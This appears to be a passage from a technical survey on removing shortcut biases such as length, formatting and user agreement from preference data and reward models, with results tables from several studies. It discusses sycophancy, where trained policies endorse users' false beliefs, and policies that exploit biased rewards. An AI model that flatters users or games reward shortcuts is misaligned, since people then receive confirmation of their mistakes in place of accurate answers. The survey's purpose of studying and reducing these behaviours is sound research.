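Moya and colleagues tested tie training on the task described earlier, in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chooses between two hotels. They added ties to 5,000 ordinary pairs until ties made up 30% of the data. In each "informative" tie, the hotels were almost equally good, but one had the best value for every surface detail and the other had the worst. In each "uninformative" tie, the slightly better hotel also had slightly better surface details.

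| Training data | Surface details as in training | Surface details random | Surface details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Informative ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by more than 22 points without reducing accuracy on familiar data. The models with ties also trained on more examples, but there were equal numbers of the two kinds of tie, so the 10-point difference between them must come from their content.

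The model with informative ties did better with reversed details than with random ones. This would make sense if the model still gave surface details a small weight. Reversed details reduce the better hotel's lead in every pair, but with a small weight they rarely reduce it enough to change the choice. Random details sometimes favour the worse hotel strongly enough to change a close choice.

In a separate set of runs, averaged over five random seeds, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when half the pairs were ties. Raising the share of ties from zero to 10% produced about half of that gain.

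Ties also helped in the neural network experiment where more ordinary data had made no difference. When ties made up a quarter of a large training set, accuracy with the surface correlations reversed rose from about 25% to about 70%. The ties added information missing from the ordinary pairs because they reversed the shortcut while keeping quality the same. With only a few thousand training pairs, ties made little visible difference.

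These results show that ties can remove a known shortcut. The data were synthetic, and the researchers used their knowledge of the surface details to build the ties. When the shortcut is unknown, they suggest varying a list of suspected features or borrowing responses from other prompts, but their experiments do not test either approach.

### Choosing which ties to use

A tied pair affects training more when the model scores the two responses further apart. If *m* is the gap between the scores, the gradient with respect to *m* is ½ tanh(m/2). This is 0.23 at a gap of 1 and 0.025 at a gap of 0.1. At a gap of zero the gradient is also zero, so the model learns nothing from a tie between responses it already scores equally.

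In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) choose a small set of ties from a larger pool. They train a model on the ordinary pairs, use it to rate the candidate ties, and then train a new model on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties. They compare two ways of rating ties against random selection.

**Selection by margin** takes the ties with the largest score gaps in either direction. It needs only the model's scores for the two responses.

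**Selection by influence** estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on surface features. Reliance is the average squared contribution of surface features to the score gaps in ordinary pairs. A tie's influence depends on how strongly it pushes the weights and on whether that push still reduces reliance after the other weights have adjusted. Some ties have negative influence, so they would increase reliance. In a log-linear model, the predictions had an error of about 4% and got the direction right for 99.8% of the ties.

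Influence is the better guide in theory, but calculating it for a language model takes a lot of computation because it depends on the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. The researchers prove that margin is the best guide available from scores alone if the surface differences among the ties are normally distributed with the same pattern as in the ordinary pairs. Both results apply to small additions of ties and don't account for overlap, so two nearly identical ties can both rank highly even though the second adds little.

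The language model experiments used two tasks. In the first, a version of the hotel task, the researchers made ties by giving the winning hotel another hotel's surface details. In the second, they inserted emojis into safe and unsafe responses to risky prompts. The safe response always won. It usually had more emojis than the unsafe one in training but fewer in the test. The ties paired the safe response with a copy that had no emojis.

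| Task, with the correlation reversed | 500 random ties | 500 ties selected by margin |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 ties selected by margin did better than 750 random ones, and on emojis, 500 did. Selection by influence was about as good as selection by margin on hotels and worse on emojis, so selection by margin, which takes less compute, seems sufficient. Its advantage over random selection shrinks as the budget approaches the size of the pool, because every method then selects nearly the same ties.

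Selecting tied pairs by margin is riskier with natural data, where some pairs labeled as ties differ in quality. A large score gap may mean that the model relies on a surface feature, or it may reflect a real difference in quality. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate pairs are not true ties, and the model correctly gives the two responses in each of them very different scores. If these 50 pairs have the largest gaps, they will make up half of the top 100, and training on them as ties will teach the model to ignore quality. The controlled experiments largely avoided this problem because the researchers changed only known surface features. With natural data, someone should check the selected ties again before training.

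### Inverting labels instead of randomising them

Some preference datasets already contain many pairs in which both answers are equally correct but one is labeled the winner. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, first train a model on documents about new facts, then use DPO to help it recall those facts. They label a reference answer as the winner in each pair and the model's own answer as the loser. Many of the model's answers are correct, so those pairs differ only in style, and ordinary DPO teaches the model to avoid correct answers.

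They have another language model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether each losing answer is factually correct. If the answer is wrong, they leave the pair unchanged. If it is right, they flip the label so that the model's own answer wins, and multiply the pair's loss by p/(1 − p), where *p* is the share of pairs whose losing answer is wrong.

The weight makes the two groups push equally hard on style. Suppose 100 of 300 pairs have a wrong loser, so *p* is ⅓ and the weight is ½. The 100 ordinary pairs push the model towards the reference style with a total strength of 100, and the 200 inverted pairs push it away with a strength of 200 × ½ = 100. These pushes cancel, leaving only the factual differences. With random labels, the first push would remain and the ties would only shrink its effect, as in the two-feature example.

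This cancellation assumes that the style difference is the same in both groups. If the difference were twice as large in the inverted pairs, those pairs would push with a strength of 200, and the model would learn to avoid the reference style. Random labels don't have this problem, because each tie pushes the style gap towards zero whatever its size.

The cancellation also holds only at the start of training. As the model learns the facts, the ordinary pairs have less effect on its style preference, while the inverted pairs keep pushing it toward the style of its own earlier answers. In a simplified case with one factual gap *F* on the ordinary pairs and one style gap shared by all pairs, the loss is smallest when the style gap is −F/2. With F = 2, the model ends up preferring the style of its own earlier answers by 1. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge this limitation and restrict training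 to stay close to the start.

Because the reference answers all ended the same way, inverting about two thirds of the pairs taught the model to avoid that ending, and it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The researchers fixed this by leaving the end-of-text token out of the DPO scores.

The method was tested on two sets of questions: QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about long stories, and AToKE, which has questions about facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year.

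| Training | QuALITY (best checkpoint) | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Plus ordinary DPO | 56.5% | 73.8% |
| Plus length-corrected DPO | 57.3% | |
| Plus style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

The AToKE result is strong evidence that the inversion matters. About 85% of the AToKE pairs differed only in style, and ordinary DPO made the model much worse. The same pattern appeared with two other base models. The harm from ordinary DPO was greatest when most rejected responses were correct and almost vanished when only about a quarter were correct.

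The evidence from QuALITY is weaker. Over three random seeds, style-debiased DPO averaged 58.6% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so its single-run lead over length-corrected DPO could be chance. Yamamoto and Kawahara also report that accuracy drops from 59.2% to 55.8% when they remove the inverted pairs, but the two runs used different learning rates. At the same learning rate, accuracy with the inverted pairs was 56.6%, so the difference was less than a point.

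Yamamoto and Kawahara did not try random labels on the same pairs, so it isn't clear which method works better. Inversion suits setups like theirs, where one source wrote all the winners, another wrote all the losers, and training is short. Random labels are safer when the style difference varies from pair to pair.

### Letting the model predict a tie

The Bradley–Terry formula assigns no probability to a tie, so both hard labels and 50% targets treat a tie as an even contest that one response still wins. Two older statistical models give ties their own probability. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) built both models into DPO.

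The Rao–Kupper model assumes that a judge declares a winner only if the difference is large enough to notice. If the first response leads by *d* and the threshold is *t*, the first wins with probability σ(d − t), the second wins with probability σ(−d − t), and otherwise they tie. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Chen and colleagues set both models so that equal responses tie half the time. With that setting, the Davidson model is equivalent to holding two independent contests, each of which the first response wins with probability σ(d/2). A response must win both contests to win, and a split is a tie.

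| Model | Equal scores: win / tie / loss | Lead of 2: win / tie / loss | Push towards zero from a tie at a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with random labels | 50% / – / 50% | 88% / – / 12% | 0.38 |
| Rao–Kupper | 25% / 50% / 25% | 71% / 25% / 4% | 0.67 |
| Davidson | 25% / 50% / 25% | 53% / 39% / 7% | 0.23 |

All three push the scores of tied responses together and differ mainly in how strongly they do so. This is the basic mechanism of tie training, so all three also depend on a fair judge of whether responses are equally good.

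Chen and colleagues tested these losses on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. When they added the ties to ordinary DPO, the policy's quality fell. With either tie model, quality was about as high as with clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to its reference copy.

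This doesn't show that random labels are harmful, because the ordinary DPO runs didn't use them. The researchers always marked the response with the slightly higher score as the winner, so any bias in the quality measure could enter the training data through the ties.

The score gaps on new translation ties are more relevant to shortcuts. A policy trained only on clear pairs often strongly preferred one of two equally good translations, and its score gaps had a standard deviation of 13.2. Adding ties to ordinary DPO reduced this to 4.8, while the Davidson model reduced it to 2.0 and Rao–Kupper to 1.3. Ordinary DPO with ties also shrank the average gap on clear pairs from 8.2 to 2.4, while the average was 4.6 with Davidson and 2.9 with Rao–Kupper. The tie models were therefore better at separating real differences from negligible ones, although Chen and colleagues did not test whether a particular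 surface feature had lost its influence.

Their summarisation ties were poorly suited to removing shortcuts. They had no quality scores to identify ties, so they trained a DPO model on all the data and, for each prompt, treated the pair with the smallest gap between the model's scores as a tie. According to the analysis in *Selective Tie Learning*, such a model learns least from these pairs. If the model had learned to prefer long summaries, it would have given two equally good summaries of very different lengths a large score gap, so they would not have selected that pair as a tie.

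## Balancing length, agreement and other known surface features

Tie pairs need someone to judge that two responses are equally good. If a program can measure the surface feature, as it can with length, a developer can instead rebalance the pairs already collected. The developer can keep only pairs whose responses match on the feature, discard pairs until the feature is equally common among winners and losers, or keep every pair and change how much each one counts in the loss.

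### Matching, resampling and reweighting

Matching on length might mean keeping only pairs whose responses differ in length by less than 10%. This selection ignores the labels, so it doesn't create a penalty on length. But the model also learns almost nothing about length from these pairs, because the two responses are nearly the same length. If the base model already favours long responses, that preference can survive training and reappear when a policy writes responses of very different lengths.

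Resampling and reweighting do use the labels. In an invented example, the longer response won 1,600 of 2,000 pairs, and a careful reviewer has checked which response in each pair is really better. Being longer triples a response's odds of winning, and so does being better. The last two columns show how many pairs the longer and the shorter response won after balancing.

| Better response | Longer won | Shorter won | Balanced overall | Balanced at equal quality |
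|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 900 | 100 | 225 to 100 | 300 to 100 |
| Neither | 600 | 200 | 150 to 200 | 200 to 200 |
| The shorter one | 100 | 100 | 25 to 100 | 33 to 100 |
| All pairs | 1,600 | 400 | 400 to 400 | 533 to 400 |

To make longer and shorter responses win equally often overall, the developer keeps one in four of the pairs that the longer response won. The shorter of two equally good responses then wins 57% of the time, so a model that fits these data will penalise length.

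Balancing at equal quality keeps one in three of the pairs that the longer response won, the ratio at which longer and shorter responses win equally often in the "neither" row. The better response then wins about three times out of four, whether it is longer or shorter. The longer response still wins 57% of all the remaining pairs, as it should, because it is more often the better one. Making every row even would teach the model that quality doesn't matter.

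The reviewer can estimate the ratio among equally good responses from a sample of pairs. The developer can then apply that ratio everywhere if length affects the odds about equally in each row. As with tie pairs, the reviewer has to be less biased than the original annotators.

The developer can multiply each pair's loss by a weight *w* instead of discarding pairs. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², estimates how many equally weighted pairs would give the same precision.

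| Method | Pairs used | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Overall, discarding pairs | 800 | 800 |
| Overall, weight of ¼ where the longer response won | 2,000 | 1,280 |
| Equal quality, discarding pairs | 933 | 933 |
| Equal quality, weight of ⅓ where the longer response won | 2,000 | 1,508 |

Weighting therefore wastes less data, and its relative advantage grows with the imbalance. If the longer response wins a share *p* of pairs, overall balancing by discarding pairs leaves 2(1 − p) of the sample, while weighting them leaves an effective 4p(1 − p). At p = 0.95, that is 10% and 19%. Copying the rarer pairs has the same effect as weighting, though a large model may memorise the copies.

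Preference data can favor length even when the longer response wins exactly half the time. If winners are 200 tokens longer than their losers in 100 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in another 100, they are still 90 tokens longer on average. A developer can avoid this by sorting pairs into narrow bins by the size of the length difference, then making the longer response win half the time in each bin.

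### What length balancing did to reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) balanced three datasets by length, in bins of 10 tokens, and trained reward models on them, starting from Llama-7B. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to open questions, Stack has technical answers labelled by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues in which a model was instructed to write the worse response. They then measured the correlation between length and score among eight responses to the same prompt.

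| Dataset | Accuracy of "choose the longer" | Model accuracy, before and after | Correlation with length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5%, 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0%, 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0%, 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 |

Some loss of accuracy is expected, since the longer response is still preferred more often in the test pairs. But on WebGPT, accuracy fell almost to chance, so the model had learned little besides length. The smaller training set probably explains only part of the drop, because the longer response is preferred in just 55.7% of WebGPT pairs and balancing need not remove many pairs.

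Such a small imbalance produced a strikingly high correlation of 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair and found that the model kept giving both responses similar scores in most pairs. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. The model may therefore learn the shortcut from a small group of easy pairs and learn little from the rest.

The correlation that remained on RLCD is harder to interpret. If better responses in that dataset tend to be longer, an unbiased reward model would also give longer responses higher scores.

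Policies trained against the balanced reward models gave mixed results. On Stack, the average response length fell from 257 tokens to 148, and simulated annotators preferred the shorter responses 57% of the time. These annotators were language models that may favour longer responses, which makes this result more convincing. On RLCD, response length fell from 94 tokens to 82, and the annotators preferred the shorter responses only 44% of the time.

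Singhal and colleagues also added pairs in which a prompt's own rejected response is ranked above a preferred response from another prompt. This lowered the correlation between reward and length to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy on any dataset. The Stack policy's responses still averaged 256 tokens, so a weaker correlation in the reward model does not guarantee shorter responses.

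### Do balanced models fail when users want long answers?

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) repeated the balancing on WebGPT with a reward model built on Vicuna-7B. They compared balancing with ODIN and with their own method, ALBM, which predicts from the prompt how much length should count. The last column of the table shows the average accuracy over the two groups of pairs, calculated from the reported errors.

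| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when the longer response won | Errors when the shorter response won | Accuracy with the groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 58.2% |
| Length-balanced | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 61.5% |

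Balancing more than doubled the errors on pairs that Bu and colleagues call "length-sensitive". They introduce these as prompts for which users want detail, but their appendix defines the group as all pairs whose label favours the longer response. A model that always chose the longer response would make no errors on this group. The increase in errors therefore does not show that balanced models fail on prompts that call for long answers.

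The balanced model's errors are much more even than the ordinary model's. If longer and shorter responses won equally often in the test data, the balanced model would be about a point more accurate. Most of its apparent loss of accuracy occurs because the test set gives higher scores to models that prefer longer responses.

The policy results are better evidence of harm. The policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote responses averaging 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning and 261 with the ordinary reward model. GPT-4o preferred its responses in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 45%. GPT-4o may favour longer responses too, but the drop in length from before reinforcement learning, together with a negative correlation, suggests that the balancing went too far.

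Bu and colleagues are probably right that the value of length depends on the prompt. A dataset can be balanced for length overall even if longer responses win too often on one kind of question and too rarely on another. A developer with enough data can balance each kind separately and exempt prompts that specify a length, because length is part of those tasks.

### Writing the missing pairs

Resampling works only if the data contain enough pairs in which the shorter response won. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead created pairs that separate length from content. They took 50,000 pairs in which the winner was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini make two kinds of edit, one that changed the length but kept the meaning and one that made the content worse but kept the length.

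Shortening a response without changing its content can show which preferences depend on length. Suppose a reference model prefers a long response *A* to a short response *B*, and A′ has the same content as *A* but the length of *B*. If the model prefers *B* to A′, the shortening alone has changed its choice. Kim and colleagues flagged a pair as biased if more than half of these edits changed the choice, which happened for 47% of pairs. They then trained reward models to prefer *B* to A′, and to prefer *A* to a worse version of the same length.

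They tested the model on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, using only pairs in which the preferred response was much shorter. Accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is still no better than guessing. Average accuracy on RewardBench was also near chance, at 49% before training and 51% after. The new model had lost most of its preference for length, but these tests provide little evidence that it had learned to recognise quality.

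The policies did better than expected from those scores. With the new reward model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 19% to 37% and the raw win rate from 28% to 33%, while responses became about 45% shorter. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gains, because a policy trained with ODIN wrote equally short responses but had a raw win rate of 11%.

The labels may be unreliable because the preference for *B* over A′ comes from the reference model, so any other bias in that model enters the data. In the pairs of equal length, the edited response is always the rejected one, so a reward model could also learn to reject text edited by GPT-4o-mini.

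Other methods leave the preference pairs unchanged. ODIN changes the model, and PRISM, from Ye and colleagues, adds penalties for shortcut features to the loss. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines balanced sampling with a length penalty. Correcting for one feature can shift optimization pressure to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty made a policy overconfident.

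### Agreement with the user

Agreement is harder to balance than length because it depends on the prompt as well as the response. For example, the response "The capital is Sydney" can agree with one user and contradict another. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when biased comparisons make a policy more likely to endorse a user's false belief.

They consider mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For a prompt *x*, let *P* be the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing response in a given pair. The bias is the average log-odds over mixed pairs:

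B(x) = average of log[P / (1 − P)].

If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits their preferences perfectly, responses that agree with the false belief get a higher average score exactly when B(x) is positive. In that case, light optimisation against the reward makes the policy agree with the belief more often.

B(x) can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in 90% of mixed pairs, and 1% of the time in the other 10%, where the false claim is absurd. They prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction on average. Under heavy optimisation the average matters less, because a few agreeing responses with very high scores can outweigh the rest.

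Preference data can cover both sides of an issue equally and still reward agreement with the user. If half of the users in a dataset say nuclear power is safe, half say it is dangerous, and the response that agrees with the user always wins, then each position wins half the time. The positions are balanced, but a model can still pick the winner in every pair by choosing the response that agrees with the user. The developer therefore has to count how often the winning response agrees with the user, as well as how often each position wins.

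For factual questions, a direct way to balance agreement is to use the same two responses in two pairs and change only the user's stated opinion. "Canberra" beats "Sydney" as the capital of Australia whether the user suggests Canberra or Sydney. The response that agrees with the user wins one pair and loses the other, so agreement no longer predicts the label. Unlike in polarity flipping, the winner must stay the same when the prompt changes.

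To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts that each included a user's mistake, and generated 64 responses agreeing with the mistake and 64 correcting it for each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As *N* grew, choosing the best of *N* responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

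They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, since someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a response that shares it. They did not test this, but having other people label the responses is an easy precaution.

### Making opinion independent of truth

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) built data of this kind for ordinary fine-tuning, with one correct answer per prompt instead of a preference pair. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented user agreed or disagreed with each claim regardless of whether it was true, and the model learned to judge the claim correctly.

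Claims that the model couldn't classify as true or false caused trouble, because the correct answers to them then amounted to random agreement and disagreement with the user. Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model on about 100,000 claims without the user's opinion and removed those it got wrong. With this filter, a model with 62 billion parameters almost always rejected false sums even when the user endorsed them, whereas the same model behaved erratically without it.

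The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, ended up agreeing with every false sum, with or without the filter. It may have passed the filter by guessing which claims were true. Balancing a surface feature helps only if the model can detect the core feature that should replace it.

The sums are only a partly independent test, because their prompts reuse the training phrase "I agree with the claim that". Questions about politics and philosophy, which have no correct answer and did not appear in the training data, gave better evidence of generalisation. On these and a set of survey questions about language research, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. All of these models date from around 2022, and the effect on current ones may differ.

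A preference dataset can use the same design by always preferring the correct verdict, whichever of the two opinions the user states. This is a drawback when users know more than the model does, because their opinions are then real evidence. The pairs should therefore cover claims the model can check, so that it can still defer to users on matters such as their own symptoms or plans.

### Weights that follow the model

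The weights in the length example depend on counts and stay fixed throughout training. *DynaCF* bases them on how the reward model currently behaves. Its rules edit the winner's surface, for instance by stripping headings or removing repetition, and the model scores the result. Let *s* be the average change in the winner's lead over the loser, plus a penalty for each edit that puts the loser ahead. The pair's weight in the loss is

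max(0.1, 1 − s).

If three separate edits reduce a lead of 2.0 to 1.8, 1.5 and 1.1, the average change is 0.53 and the pair gets a weight of 0.47. The edited responses affect only the weights and never serve as training examples.

A plain, short winner has little to edit, and a pair without a valid edit keeps its full weight. The method therefore tends to downweight pairs that fit the shortcut and keep those that contradict it, as the ¼ weights do in the length example. This could overcorrect, since a well-formatted winner may also be the better response. But unlike fixed weights, these weights rise again once the edits no longer affect the model.

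*DynaCF* trained two Qwen3 models on human preferences with and without the weights. RM-Bench includes a hard split where presentation is a poor guide to quality.

| Benchmark | 4B, ordinary | 4B, weighted | 8B, ordinary | 8B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
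| RewardBench | 83.2% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% |

The gains are largest on the hard split, where a method against shortcuts should help most. They are smaller for the larger model, and the 4B model still scores 50.0% on the hard split, which is chance level for two-way choices.

The weights need to be recalculated throughout training, which adds about 12% to the computation. When the developers calculated them only once, before training, the 4B model's overall RM-Bench score fell to 66.4%, below the 69.0% from ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts, so its responses are little help in predicting which pairs will teach them.

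Adding the edited responses as extra preference pairs also lowered the scores slightly. This result may not apply to editing in general, because these edits keep the original label. They teach the model that a response can win without the surface feature, whereas a tie would teach it that the feature adds no value.

One weakness is that *s* is measured in units of reward. Score gaps usually grow during training, so even if a model's relative reliance on formatting stays constant, it will produce larger changes later on, and more pairs will fall to the minimum weight of 0.1.

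### Filtering out whatever is easy

Unlike the methods above, adversarial filtering doesn't need a list of features to measure or edit. The dataset builder trains a model on the task, removes the examples the model solves easily, and can repeat this with a stronger model. Several language benchmarks used this approach, including WinoGrande, which tests commonsense reasoning. A later version, AFLite, aimed to remove any artifact in such data.

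With preference pairs, the filtering model could be a baseline that sees only the responses, not the prompt. Removing every pair it gets right would create the kind of reversed shortcut that Gururangan and colleagues warned about. If the baseline chooses the longer response, for example, only pairs with shorter winners remain. Lowering the weight of easy pairs until the baseline does no better than chance is safer, but it still discards signs of real quality that don't depend on the prompt.

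*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that this approach cannot succeed completely. It begins with four training examples, in which "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases, and it will then get "not very good" wrong.

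Balancing pairs of words as well as single words can remove the task from the data. Suppose each input has two digits and the label is 1 only when the digits differ. Neither digit alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs means adding each input again with the opposite label, which leaves nothing to learn. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document would do the same to any dataset.

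Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People rely on defaults when context is missing, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on data in which gifts please and disappoint people equally often would lose that default. They accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and improves generalisation, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think a model should not use as defaults.

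The argument against balancing everything is sound, but the two-digit example also shows why selective balancing works. Polarity flipping has the same structure. One digit corresponds to the reader (a child or an oceanographer) and the other to the style of the explanation. Neither alone predicts which explanation wins, but whether they match does. Removing this signal would require adding pairs in which the child's prompt favours the technical explanation, and those labels would be wrong.

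When a prompt doesn't state a length, a reward model should still favor responses of a suitable length. Balancing length without regard to quality would remove this preference, so length should be balanced only among equally good responses. A response that omits something important or buries it in padding is worse than one that doesn't, so the model can still learn to score it lower.

A strong model can still find correlations nobody has listed, and no dataset can balance them all. In 2022, Schwartz and Stanovsky described an arms race in which dataset builders filtered more aggressively and larger models soon solved the filtered datasets. Scores on WinoGrande, for example, rose from 79% to 90%. They recommend letting models abstain when the input doesn't settle the answer. For preference data, that means labelling such pairs as ties instead of forcing a choice.

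## Testing whether the shortcut is gone

A model trained on balanced data can still use the shortcut. It may have kept a preference from its base model, learned a version of the pattern that the balancing did not remove, or swapped one surface feature for another. The table lists five tests, starting with the weakest.

| Test | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
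| Accuracy of a partial-input baseline | Part of the input gives away the label | Rules that combine several parts, and whether the trained model uses any of them |
| Consistency across a contrast set | The model ignores an edit that matters | Edits that nobody wrote |
| Accuracy when a surface feature favours the loser | The model gives that feature too much weight | Overcorrection, and features that nobody named |
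| Stability under rewording | Irrelevant wording changes the verdict | Shortcuts that survive rewording, such as length |
| Behaviour of a policy optimised against the model | The policy has found something to exploit | Features that nobody measured, and the final judge's own mistakes |

The partial-input baseline takes little compute because it tests only the data, while the other four tests need the trained model. If a developer has reversed every question, a model that sees only the responses should score 50%. On 2,000 held-out pairs the standard error is about 1.1 points, so a score of 54% means something in the responses still predicts the label.

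### Keeping edited copies together

Edits, reversals and swaps create groups of pairs that share text, and a random split divides these groups between the training and test data. Suppose each prompt has one original pair and four edited ones, and 80% of pairs go into training. A test pair then has a 99.8% chance of sharing its prompt with at least one training pair.

The resulting error can make test accuracy too high or too low. Crome compares each winner with several worsened copies of it. A model that memorised the winner from one of these pairs in training would pick it again in the test pairs regardless of what the edits changed, so its test accuracy would be too high. Reversed questions can make test accuracy too low, because a model that memorised response *a* as the winner of a training pair gets the test pair wrong when *a* loses there.

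The developer therefore has to keep each whole group, along with any near-duplicate prompts, on one side of the split. The same editor will still have written both the training and test edits, so a second test set from a different editor is a useful check.

### Right answers that should score alike

A contrast set for a reward model should include both edits that change a response's quality and differences that don't affect it. Part of a newer benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), comes close to this with 102 prompts that each have several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread in scores among the right ones.

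For example, suppose a model gives red 3.0, green 2.4 and violet 1.8, and its best-scoring wrong answer, brown, gets 1.5. The ranking is correct, but violet leads brown by only 0.3, while red leads violet by 1.2. A policy trained on these scores would gain more by switching from violet to red than by switching from brown to violet.

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Its other five domains are factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and focus. Each prompt in these domains has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. In the focus domain, a language model alters the prompt slightly to elicit wrong responses that don't quite fit the original. This is a harder version of the mismatched prompts used to train RRM.

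| Model (scores from 2025) | Average | Precise instructions | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B | 80.5 | 48.8 | 97.0 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 46.3 | 96.6 | 67.4 |

The smaller Skywork model nearly always picks the response that fits the prompt, but it does much worse on ties, where answers are equally good. Surface features can easily determine how it ranks those answers. But a low ties score does not prove that the model relies on a shortcut, because the score also penalises ranking a wrong answer above a right one.

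### Pairs in which the loser looks better

A developer can test for reliance on a particular surface feature by varying it separately from correctness. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected a right and a wrong response to each of 1,327 prompts and had GPT-4o produce three versions of each response: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right response is more elaborate than the wrong one in the three "easy" comparisons, matches its style in the three "normal" ones, and is less elaborate in the three "hard" ones.

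In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct answer and 4.47 to a copy made wrong by changing "superposition" to "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

The table adds two simple rules for comparison.

| Rule or model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more elaborate response | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Choose the plainer response | 0% | 50% | 100% |
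| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the best overall average in October 2024, at 70.1%, but style outweighed correctness in more than half of its hard comparisons. SOLAR had the highest hard accuracy of the three because it favours plain responses. A model that always chose the plainer response would score 100% on hard comparisons, so hard accuracy alone would reward overcorrection. A developer should report easy and hard accuracy together, since the gap between them shows the direction of the bias. These scores are old, but the best reward model trained with *DynaCF* in 2026 still got only slightly more than half of the hard comparisons right.

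The benchmark itself contains some unintended clues. For 284 of the 441 safety prompts, GPT-4o wrote the safe response and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful one, so a model could tell them apart by writing style. In the chat domain, the detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351, so even the "normal" comparisons are not quite matched on length.

When Liu and colleagues used DPO policies as reward models, computing the scores without the reference copy lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points. Without that copy, a response's score also includes how probable the response already was under the base model.

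RM-Bench reports a correlation of 0.55 between its scores and the performance of policies trained with the same reward models, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. This is encouraging but weak evidence (p = 0.07). It comes from only four reward models across three kinds of task, and the researchers used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code.

### Rewording both responses

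RM-Bench can only find a bias towards the styles its builders chose, but rewording the test text can find a wider range of biases. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways, such as adding spaces around punctuation, imitating typing errors, and translating text into Spanish and back. They require only that the ranking of the two responses stay the same, because an alteration like extra quotation marks could reasonably lower both scores.

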